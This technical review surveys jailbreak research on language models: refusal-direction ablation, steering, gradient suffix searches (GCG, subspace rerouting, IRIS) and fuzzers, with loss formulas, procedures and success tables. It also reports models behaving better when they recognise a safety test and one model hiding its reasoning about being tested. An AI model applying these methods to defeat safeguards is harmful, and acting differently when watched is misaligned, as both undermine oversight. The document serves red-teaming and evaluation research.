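Proofs that handle a language model one block at a time start from states in the middle of the network, and a tester who only wants to find failures can start there too. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or removing one, while it runs. This lets the tester create a dangerous state directly instead of searching for a prompt that produces it. But users of a deployed model can only send it text, so the resulting failure matters to them only if the state is reachable, meaning that some prompt produces it.

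The two-neuron network shows what the tester gains and loses. Suppose the tester ignores x₁ and x₂ and draws h₁ and h₂ directly, each at random between 0 and 1. Their sum is above 0.99 in 51% of draws, so the first failure takes about two tries on average, compared with 199 for random inputs. But no input can make the sum larger than 1, so only about 2% of these failures are reachable. Here the tester can pick them out by solving for the input:

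x₁ = (1 + h₁ + h₂) / 2, x₂ = (1 + h₂ − h₁) / 2

The state (0.6, 0.395) comes from the input (0.9975, 0.3975), so it is a real failure. The state (0.9, 0.9) would need x₁ = 1.4, which is outside the allowed range. With this check, the tester finds a real failure after about 100 draws, half as many as with random inputs. Nobody has a similar formula for finding the prompt that produces a given state in a language model.

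### Starting a program in the middle

Software testers have used the same shortcut. Ordinary symbolic execution starts at the beginning of a program and often runs out of time before it reaches code deep inside. UC-KLEE, the tool Ramos and Engler (2015) present in *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution*, starts at any function the tester chooses and treats its arguments as unknowns. It creates data structures as the function uses them. For example, if the code follows a pointer, UC-KLEE creates an object for it to point to.

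The method is "under-constrained" because the unknowns lack the restrictions the rest of the program would have placed on them. One function in BIND, a widely used domain name server, compares two blocks of memory, each stored with its length. UC-KLEE treated the length as independent of the block's size, so it reported hundreds of reads past the end of a block. A one-line rule linking the two removed 623 error reports, about 7.5% of the total for BIND.

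Ramos and Engler used the tool to check 811 patches to BIND and OpenSSL. They ran the old and new versions of each function on the same unknowns and looked for crashes that only the new version produced, since an impossible input would usually crash both. Even so, nearly all the reports were false:

| | BIND | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of new crashes | 2,446 | 1,423 |
| Reports left after filtering | 35 | 25 |
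| True bugs among them | 3 | 5 |

The filtering combined hand-written rules with a check for functions that contradict themselves, such as one that finds a pointer to be empty and then uses it. It removed about 98% of the false alarms and none of the true bugs, leaving few enough reports to read by hand. Across all its checks on patches, UC-KLEE found 12 distinct bugs, including an OpenSSL vulnerability that was nearly six years old. Galois' *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution with Crucible*, which describes a later tool, calls the freedom to start at any function both the method's greatest strength and its fundamental limitation.

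### The refusal direction

The best-known steering experiment on refusal dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests. At a given layer and token position, they averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted:

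r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference-of-means vector gives one candidate for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate requests while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They then used it in two ways. Adding r to the activations on a harmless request moves them towards the average for harmful ones. Ablation removes whatever part of an activation x lies along r, at every layer and position. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1,

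x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r̂, and ablation turns it into (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0. The average harmless request has a component of 1.4, so ablation goes past the harmless average to a value that may be unusual for both kinds of request.

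Ablation sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests in all 13 models. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A tester can also build the ablation permanently into the weights, with the same effect. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues compared this version with GCG, a gradient-guided search that optimises a separate text attack for each request:

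| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction, which the model reads before the user's request. With Llama-2's default system prompt, the text attack succeeded more often than the internal edit at all three model sizes. The success rate of steering along one direction is therefore not an upper limit on how often prompts can succeed, even though steering gives the tester far more control.

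Later work has complicated the single-direction account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different types of refusal have distinct directions. These directions share a large component, and ablating a direction built from a mixture of 11 sets of refusals reduced refusal broadly. Other attacks suppress individual neurons linked to safe behaviour.

### An audit of eight open models

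*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to eight open models as a safety audit. It compared two ways of finding and applying a vector for jailbroken behaviour. Universal Steering learns the vector from labelled prompts and applies it at every layer. Representation Engineering takes the main direction along which contrasting pairs of prompts differ, and applies it only at the most influential layers.

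The strength of the edit matters as much as its direction. The models mostly kept refusing under weak steering and produced gibberish under strong steering. Agarwal and colleagues used ten trial requests to find the range between these extremes, chose the strength that gave the most compliant answers, and tested it on 100 new requests.

| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
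| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

The two methods disagree so much that a low score from one is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is. Under Universal Steering, the small Phi model appears almost immune and the large one vulnerable, while Representation Engineering gives the opposite result. The zeros for GPT-oss-120B mean the search found no usable steering strength. As the strength increased, the model went from mostly refusing to mostly producing gibberish. Agarwal and colleagues call the model robust, but a different vector might work. They also used a single language model, Grok-4, both to write the requests and to judge the answers.

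These percentages measure a real risk for models with public weights, since anyone who downloads the model can steer it. If users can reach a model only through text, the percentages don't show whether a prompt could have the same effect.

### Why a steered state almost never matches a prompt

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a proof that partly answers whether a prompt can reach the same state as steering. Because the vocabulary is fixed, every possible prompt can be listed, and each produces one state at a given layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space. A steering vector moves the model's state away from one of these points and is extremely unlikely to land exactly on another.

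Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's own state as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. With random initial weights, an exact match therefore has probability zero for any given pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them match is also zero. An earlier result extends the argument from random weights to trained ones.

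The proof covers random steering vectors and difference-of-means vectors. A tester could choose a vector to match another prompt's state at one token, but the two runs' states would almost surely differ at the next token. These theorems all concern adding a fixed vector, so their proofs do not apply directly to ablation, which removes a different amount from each activation.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from steered states in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used SipIt, which tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered ones it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they forced it to pick the nearest token each time, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, which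 then produced the model's ordinary response.

The researchers then looked for other prompts that might reach the steered states. One method placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, they put the steered response into the prompt and told the model to copy it. The model reproduced the text word for word, but its activations differed from the steered ones.

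### What the proof leaves open

Even if no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, some prompt might come close. For comparison, a random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than three decimal places, but it is never more than 0.0005 from a number with three. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can come to a steered state for future work.

Real models also store activations with limited precision, which the proof does not cover. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 4,200 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those prompts must share exactly the same vector at their last position. The argument from isolated points therefore needs exact arithmetic, though this does not show that any prompt produces a particular steered vector. Mishra and colleagues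 repeated their experiments on a model compressed to 4 bits and obtained similar results.

The failure at the first token is also less surprising than it sounds. In these models, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the first state depends on a single token. SipIt therefore had only one candidate per vocabulary entry to compare with the steered state. A jailbreak, however, can add thousands of tokens before the request and change every later state.

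Distance between whole activation vectors may be the wrong measure. Suppose steering moves a state 5 units along the refusal direction and changes nothing else. A jailbreak might move it the same 5 units along that direction and 12 units in unrelated directions, because its text is about other things. The jailbreak's state is then 12 units from the steered state, while the state for the original request, which the model refuses, is only 5 units away. The distances in the experiment with harmful examples could have grown for this reason, even if the examples affected refusal exactly as steering does.

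Arditi and colleagues found direct evidence that text can move a model along the refusal direction. In their experiments, adversarial suffixes, strings that an optimiser appends to a request, suppressed this direction, and some prompt searches now optimise for that suppression. Researchers have also started to design steering that imitates prompting, as in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). Such steering might produce states closer to those a prompt can reach.

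Mishra and colleagues do report one case where steering and text gave very different results. They tested seven models on 572 harmful requests with a simple text attack, which fixes the first word of the response so that it sounds like compliance. On six of the models, the text attack succeeded 77% to 99.7% of the time and steering succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The seventh was a Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's activations during training so that it learns to refuse despite the perturbation. On that model, steering succeeded on 91% of requests and the text attack succeeded on none.

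This case shows that a model can be vulnerable to steering and still resist one particular text attack. The researchers report no stronger text attack against it, so the case doesn't show that the model resists text attacks in general. The success rates are also inflated, because any response that contained none of a list of refusal phrases counted as a success. Gibberish would count under this rule, and four of the seven models met it on 40% to 56% of requests without any attack.

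### Whether internal attacks predict text attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that is easier than another to break by tampering with its internals is also easier to break with text. This question does not depend on whether any prompt reaches the same internal state as the tampering.

The researchers built most of their test models by unlearning, which is training intended to remove specific knowledge, here of hazardous biology. They took eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B. They ran 11 attacks on each version and measured how much its score on a biology test recovered. Five attacks used text. The other six, which they call model tampering, altered the model: one perturbed the embeddings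 at its input, one perturbed the activations at an inner layer, one removed the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the weights on small datasets, one of which contained only ordinary encyclopedia text.

The success rates of perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations, removing weights and fine-tuning on ordinary text all correlated positively with those of the text attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious estimate, because the better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

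The UK AI Security Institute supplied a harder test, a private text attack whose details most of the team did not know. Correlations with this attack were weaker, and only two methods, removing weights and fine-tuning on ordinary text, still tracked it clearly. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the worst result from any text attack on a model. Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, but tampering attacks did not consistently help to predict the average text attack.

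Most of the 65 models are successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they are not 65 independent pieces of evidence. For this reason, Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. All 65 models also derive from Llama-3-8B.

The estimates from fine-tuning are sometimes too cautious to be informative. For the unlearning method with the best overall score, the strongest text attack raised accuracy on the biology test from 26% to 28%, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%. An attack that restores nearly all the knowledge in almost every model gives a safe upper estimate, but it does little to show which models a text attack can break.

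The results were less clear for jailbreaks, the subject closest to the refusal experiments. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with anything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the five text attacks, which is unsurprising with only nine models. Fine-tuning was again more successful than the best of those text attacks on every model except the compliant one. It was not generally more successful than Cascade, a private attack that spreads its text over several turns of conversation, although the success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade. One of the nine models had the same kind of latent adversarial training as the model that resisted Mishra and colleagues' text attack.

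Tampering was also usually cheaper to run. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes gradients:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (text) | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt (text) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR (text) | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST (text) | 630 | 0 |
| Perturbing embeddings or activations | 600 | 600 |
| Removing weights | 224 | 0 |
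| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The remaining text attack, a prompt written by hand, needed no passes. The counts are only a rough guide to how much computation the attacks use, since some passes process far more text than others, and the paper's list of settings includes a few fine-tuning runs of 25 to 50 steps.

### How both results can hold

Mishra and colleagues compare individual states, while Che and colleagues compare success rates across models. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation's component along the refusal direction is above 2, and no prompt can lower this component by more than 4. On harmful requests, the component is 3 in model A and 10 in model B. Steering by ablation sets it to 0 in both models, so both comply. A prompt can also make A comply, but it can lower B's component only to 6, so B still refuses. The prompt that defeats A also changes the rest of the activation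 vector, so it never reproduces the steered state. Steering still reveals a real weakness in A, but it gives a false alarm for B.

A test that always removes the whole component cannot distinguish A from B. The tester learns more by measuring how much must be removed before refusal stops, which is 1 unit for A and 8 for B. Che and colleagues similarly limited the size of the perturbation in their attacks on embeddings and activations. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses graded ablation to compare, within the same model, refusals in ordinary conversation with refusals of requests that involve calling a tool. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, a weaker edit was enough to stop refusals of the tool requests. This suggests testers should look for text attacks on tool use first.

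Ramos and Engler treated crashes inside functions as leads and filtered thousands of them before accepting a few as bugs. When users can only send text, a failure caused by steering should also be treated as a lead. Confirming it is hard because there is no comparably quick filter, and the tester has to find a prompt that produces the failure.

### Steering in system cards

Anthropic reports a different use of steering in the system cards it publishes with new models. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Asking the model whether it suspects a test is unreliable, so Anthropic's researchers look for directions in its activations that represent this suspicion, suppress them and run the test again. Prompts can reach the state they want, in which the model doesn't suspect a test, because ordinary users put the model in that state every day, but the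 edit may not reproduce it accurately.

An early example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. According to *balancing rigor and utility*, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% in the original test to 8% after researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested. Mishra and colleagues describe the 8% as the result of one trial with one vector.

Reports on the 2026 system cards describe the same pattern. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical essay on the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that suppressing such vectors increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* gives a similar account of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* adds that in about 29% of test sessions the model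 internally represented being tested without mentioning it, and that suppression worsened its behaviour consistently but not dramatically. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included a section of white-box analyses in its chapter on how far to trust the alignment assessment.

The increase in misbehaviour has two possible explanations. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, in which case the steered result is closer to its behaviour in real use. Or the edit may have damaged the model's safety training. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that even carelessly chosen edits can weaken safe behaviour. A tester could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the test with unrelated vectors of the same size. If those caused as much misbehaviour, awareness of the test would not explain it.

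Anthropic has also considered steering as a safeguard. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the first version of the Claude Fable 5 card listed steering vectors among the methods the company could use, without notifying the user, to make the model less effective at building highly capable AI. Anthropic has since changed this policy.

Newer models make it more important to know how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its behavioural audit. In 43% of them, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour,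 or in which direction.

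## Gradient search for prompts that produce a chosen internal state

Gradients can guide a search for a prompt that reproduces a steered failure in a language model, a task that constraint solvers cannot do. In the two-neuron network, a tester can start from a random input and keep moving it in the direction that raises h₁ + h₂ fastest, without leaving the unit square. From the right-hand, top and bottom triangles, the search always reaches an input that makes the network fail. In the left-hand triangle both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A tester who restarts from a random input each time the search gets stuck needs 1.33 starts on average, each of several steps, while random testing needs 199 tests.

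### Ranking token swaps

Small steps are impossible in a prompt, because there is nothing between one token and another. Suppose a tester appends a suffix of 20 tokens to a request and improves it one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about a million possible swaps, too many to run the model on each. A single backward pass gives an estimate for all of them. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing token i with token v changes the loss by about

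ΔL ≈ g · (e_v − e_i)

This first-order estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a token swap is usually a large one. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, a and b, the loss is (a − 1)² + b², and the current token is at (0, 0). The loss is 1 and its gradient is (−2, 0). The estimated change in loss is −2 for a token at (1, 0) and −4 for a token at (2, 3), so the second token ranks higher. But it raises the loss to 10, while the first lowers it to 0. *TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes such errors to the dot product, which can rank a long step in a poor direction above a shorter step in the right one.

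The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, and repeats. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. In the runs that Che and colleagues counted, it made 512 forward passes for every backward pass, so most of its computation goes into testing swaps.

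### Why an affirmative opening is a poor target

A judge's verdict is a yes-or-no outcome with no gradient. GCG replaces it with a surrogate, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains: the probability that the response begins with a chosen phrase of compliance. For a prompt x and a target opening y, GCG minimises

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

A model can produce this opening and then refuse. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) shows a GCG example in which Gemma 2 2B opened as intended and declined in the next sentence. GCG also does badly on many newer models. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) lists GCG success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, of 32.7% for Llama-2 7B, 5.0% for Gemma 2 9B and 1.9% for Llama-3 8B.

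Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found further evidence that an opening phrase is a poor target for the search. They optimised 50 suffixes, each for a different request, and tested each suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama-3, suffixes worked on their own requests 2% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 18% of all the requests. For Llama-2, the figures were 34% and 88%. Part of this gap arises because the best suffix was chosen and scored on the same requests. But suffixes also did better on average across all the requests than on their own requests, which selection cannot explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that successful suffixes switch off a general refusal mechanism, which the search reaches only indirectly by aiming at an opening phrase.

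Much of a GCG jailbreak suffix's effect occurs inside the model before the first word of the response appears. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested this on 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks by intervening on the few fixed tokens that chat software places between the user's text and the response. Stopping those tokens from attending to the suffix made nearly all the jailbreaks fail. Even when the response was forced to begin with the affirmative phrase, the same block stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from successful prompts into failed ones made most of the failed ones succeed.

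### Subspace rerouting

If refusal depends on activations partway through the model, a tester can target those activations directly. *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks* (Le magicien quantique, 2024) tried this on Qwen 1.8B, keeping GCG's search but changing the objective to the cosine similarity between the model's activation at one layer and the refusal direction. The search reduced the similarity from 0.48 to almost exactly zero and then to −0.05, but the model refused every time. Padding the request with a repeated meaningless character also lowered the similarity without producing an answer.

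The project's author suggested that near-zero similarity may mean little in so many dimensions. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so an activation can be perpendicular to the refusal direction without resembling the activation for a harmless request.

Winninger and colleagues developed the idea into subspace rerouting, which aims at a region of activation space at several layers. They call this region the acceptance subspace and locate it as follows:

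1. Take 60 harmful requests and change a few words in each to make a harmless counterpart. The pairs share their style and most of their wording, so a classifier cannot rely on those differences.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activation at the last token, layer by layer.
3. Train a linear probe at each layer to separate harmful from harmless. On Llama 3.2 1B, the probes were at least 95% accurate from the third layer onwards.
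4. Treat the harmless side of each probe's boundary as the acceptance subspace for that layer.

The search then looks for a suffix that moves the activations of a harmful request across the boundary. If eₖ is the activation at targeted layer k, pₖ the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful, and αₖ a weight, the loss is

L = −Σₖ αₖ log(1 − pₖ(eₖ))

GCG's token search minimises this loss. Each pass can stop at the last targeted layer, so some attacks ran only a third of the model. A second version used the refusal direction as its target.

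| Model | Success, probe target | Success, refusal-direction target | Success, one GCG attempt | Time, probe target | Time, one GCG attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 81% | 6 s | 35 min |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 5% | 18 s | 94 min |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 0% | 1 min | 117 min |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 20% | 4 min | 54 min |

Training the probes took about 15 additional minutes, once per model. Winninger and colleagues summarise the success rates as 80% to 95%, but the top of that range comes from Qwen, where the choice of target hardly mattered. A third version of the method targeted the attention heads thought to control refusal, and on Qwen it worked equally well with randomly chosen late heads. On the other three models, attacks that targeted the probes succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, and GCG succeeded much less often.

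The table does not isolate the effect of the internal target, because the new search also restarts from saved candidates when it stalls. A test on Llama 3.2 1B with three-token suffixes is more informative. Aiming at one middle layer never produced a jailbreak. The activation crossed the boundary there, but later layers moved it back to the harmful side. Adding a late layer raised success to 54%, and adding a third layer between them raised it to 100%. Knowing where refusal becomes stable therefore made a large difference. The 2024 project may have failed because its search aimed at only one layer.

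On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe version in the table succeeded twice as often as the refusal-direction version. Winninger and colleagues found that the probes' boundaries were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so both versions aimed at nearly the same region. They suspect that the refusal-direction version used a poorly chosen loss, which suggests that the form of the objective can matter as much as the knowledge of model internals it uses.

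Rerouting also provides evidence on whether prompts can imitate steering. The successful suffixes kept activations on the acceptance side of the refusal direction through later layers, including layers the search had not targeted. After direct steering, activations drifted back towards refusal between the edited layers. The suffixes also kept the overall distribution of activations closer to normal than steering did. But the researchers set a stronger target for the suffixes than for steering, so the comparison of how well each method suppressed refusal is uneven.

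### Adding internal terms to GCG

Huang and colleagues kept an output target and added an internal one. Their objective, IRIS, is

L(x) = −(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β Σ (r̂ · h)²

The sum runs over the activations h at the last input token, across all layers, and r̂ is the refusal direction. The target response y is also new. It is what the model writes when the tester removes the refusal direction from its activations. On 50 requests to Llama-3, GCG succeeded 2% of the time and IRIS 58%. A version with the internal term and a standard affirmative opening reached 50%, so the internal term accounts for most of the gain. Reweighting the terms and using the model's own steered response as the target added the rest. A variant that found its safety target with a sparse autoencoder was consistently weaker.

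The benefit was less consistent when Huang and colleagues added IRIS to AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from a handwritten jailbreak, and tried the resulting suffixes on other models. Success rose from 56% to 76% on GPT-4o but fell from 70% to 56% on a Mistral model with a defence that acts on internal representations. A tester can also improve the target without any knowledge of the model's internals. *Don't Say No* (2025) adds refusal suppression to the usual affirmative target and reports higher success than earlier attacks.

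Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term that rewards attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens before the response. They optimised each suffix on one request and measured the share of other requests on which it also worked. The average rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5, without extra computation. But starting ordinary GCG from a handwritten jailbreak gave mostly similar gains, so a tester could have obtained much of the improvement without analysing the model's internals. The analysis does help to explain why such jailbreaks make good starting points, since they already draw strong attention.

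Attention was a weaker target on its own. Winninger and colleagues' third version, which mainly optimized for smaller outputs from the selected attention heads, succeeded on only 14% to 34% of requests on models other than Qwen, even with several attempts per request.

### When the search hits its target and the model still refuses

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, removed the output target altogether. On Llama-2 7B, they ran GCG's search for the same number of steps with different objectives, each based on the refusal direction, and scored the results in several ways:

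| Method | Response contains no refusal phrase | HarmBench judge marks it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Suppress the direction at one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Suppress it at all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Remove the direction by editing activations | 98% | 62% |

Suppressing the direction everywhere almost matched the direct edit in the count of refusal phrases, but had almost no effect by the judge's assessment. Cakar and colleagues take the phrase counts as evidence that refusal is spread across layers, but the judge's results do not show that the broader objective works better. The suffixes mostly changed how the model responded without making it answer the harmful request.

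A suffix can achieve a low loss without producing a harmful answer, because it can change the subject. Winninger and colleagues' probes measured whether a request looked harmful, so a search could satisfy them by making the model treat the request as harmless. Llama answered nearly all their requests about explosives with cake recipes. The probes' training data was skewed towards computer hacking, which added to the problem, and some responses were harmless programs named after the requested weapon. In one run, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes worked, but the one with the lowest loss did not.

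The model may also have more than one mechanism that triggers refusal. Suppose it refuses whenever either of two internal quantities, u and v, is above 1, and both are about 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. A probe that reads only u classifies every ordinary request correctly. But a search can satisfy the probe by lowering u to 0 while v stays at 3, and the model still refuses. Experiments that edit activations suggest that real models have this redundancy. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction was not enough for models of 8 billion parameters or more, and that Qwen3 8B needed at least three removals before success passed 50%. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, removing one direction from Llama-3 8B gave 15% success and removing several gave 88%.

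Reversing the target is a simple way to check whether an internal signal helps the search. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for a genetic search that used a probe to select prompts. On Llama 3.2 3B, with a linear probe at the first layer, the search succeeded on 96% of requests whether it favoured prompts that the probe rated less likely or more likely to cause refusal. The mutations alone were enough, so the high success rate was not evidence that the probe helped. Subspace rerouting on Llama 3.2 1B passes a related test, since its three-token suffixes never worked when the search targeted one layer.

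### Local minima and unnatural text

A token search can stall when no single swap lowers the loss, even if changing two tokens together would. Results also depend on the random seed. When Huang and colleagues restarted GCG from ten random seeds, the number of requests a suffix could jailbreak varied significantly.

Cakar and colleagues' second method, Soft-GCG, keeps a probability for every token at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. The search can then take small gradient steps while it gradually concentrates the probability on one token. On Llama-2 7B, it took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and had a higher success rate, measured by counting refusal phrases. Soft-GCG aims at an affirmative opening and uses no knowledge of refusal directions, so a better optimiser alone can give a large speed-up. But in the Gemma 3 family, its success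 rate fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion.

Suffixes from these searches are usually gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch. Winninger and colleagues found that about 30% of their five-token suffixes were readable, but longer ones were harder to interpret. Their suffixes also transferred poorly to other models. The best transfer rate was 33%, and half of the 12 model pairs had a rate of zero.

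Gibberish also affects the model differently from ordinary language. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, to the attention output just before the response. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the fixed tokens cut success on a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%. It lowered scores on ordinary tasks by at most about 2 percentage points. A developer who tested only with gradient-built suffixes could mistake this for a general defence against jailbreaks, but handwritten ones depend less on the mechanism it weakens.

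## Internal signals as feedback for mutating prompts

Fuzzers for language models avoid gibberish by starting from jailbreaks that people wrote and changing them a little at a time. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which is modelled on AFL, starts with a pool of handwritten templates, each with a slot for a harmful request. In each round it picks a template, rewrites it, inserts a request and sends the result to the model. It adds the new template to the pool only if a judge finds the response harmful. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) follows the same rule.

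### When every candidate fails

A pass-or-fail rule guides the search only if some candidates pass. One of the scheduling rules that Yu and colleagues tested gives each template the score

score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the tool has picked it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. If every candidate has failed, every template's r̄ is zero, and the tool picks the template it has tried least. The pool doesn't grow either, so the search stays within one mutation of the original templates.

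Suppose a template works only after three particular changes, and each mutation has an independent 1 in 100 chance of making each change. If only full success counts, all three changes must occur in the same mutation, which takes a million tries on average. If a score improves with each change, the search can keep each one when it appears and find all three in about 180 tries on average.

Feedback from outside the model can carry more information than pass or fail. PAIR uses a second language model to read each refusal and revise the prompt in response. *AutoDAN* (2023) introduced a genetic search that ranks candidates by log P(t | p), the log-probability that prompt p leads to an affirmative opening t. This score is continuous, but it shares a weakness with GCG's target because a model can open with agreement and then refuse. An internal signal therefore has to outperform both kinds of feedback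 as well as a pass-or-fail verdict.

The methods below compute a score from the model's activations and favour the candidates whose score is lowest, or closest to a target. They are therefore closer to directed fuzzing than to coverage-guided fuzzing. AFL keeps inputs that produce new behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues rewarded prompts on similar grounds in a small test of coverage guidance. A search that minimises one score does not reward novelty, so it may return many versions of a single weakness. A low internal score also does not guarantee that the model complies, whereas AFLGo's distance reaches zero only when a run reaches the target code.

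### The alarm score in NeuronFuzz

Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, carried out the most extensive test of this idea in August 2026. Their tool reads a "safety alarm score" between 0 and 1, which they construct once for each model:

1. Run the model on thousands of harmful and harmless requests and record the neurons in its feed-forward blocks, keeping each neuron's highest value over the prompt.
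2. Include pairs in which the same jailbreak template surrounds a harmful request and a harmless one, so that the template's style cannot reveal the label.
3. Fit a linear classifier on many random samples of these data and note which neurons receive the largest weights each time.
4. Keep the neurons that most of the fits select, as long as their weight is positive in at least three-quarters of those fits, and train a final classifier on them alone.

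For step 4, let B be the number of fits, and let n⁺ and n⁻ be the numbers of fits that selected a neuron with a positive and a negative weight. The selection rate and sign consistency are

s = (n⁺ + n⁻) / B, c = max(n⁺, n⁻) / (n⁺ + n⁻)

A neuron that 80 of 100 fits select, 76 of them with a positive weight, has s = 0.8 and c = 0.95. The alarm score of a prompt x is then

S(x) = sigmoid(w · z(x) + b)

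where z(x) lists the rescaled activations of the selected neurons, w and b come from training, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

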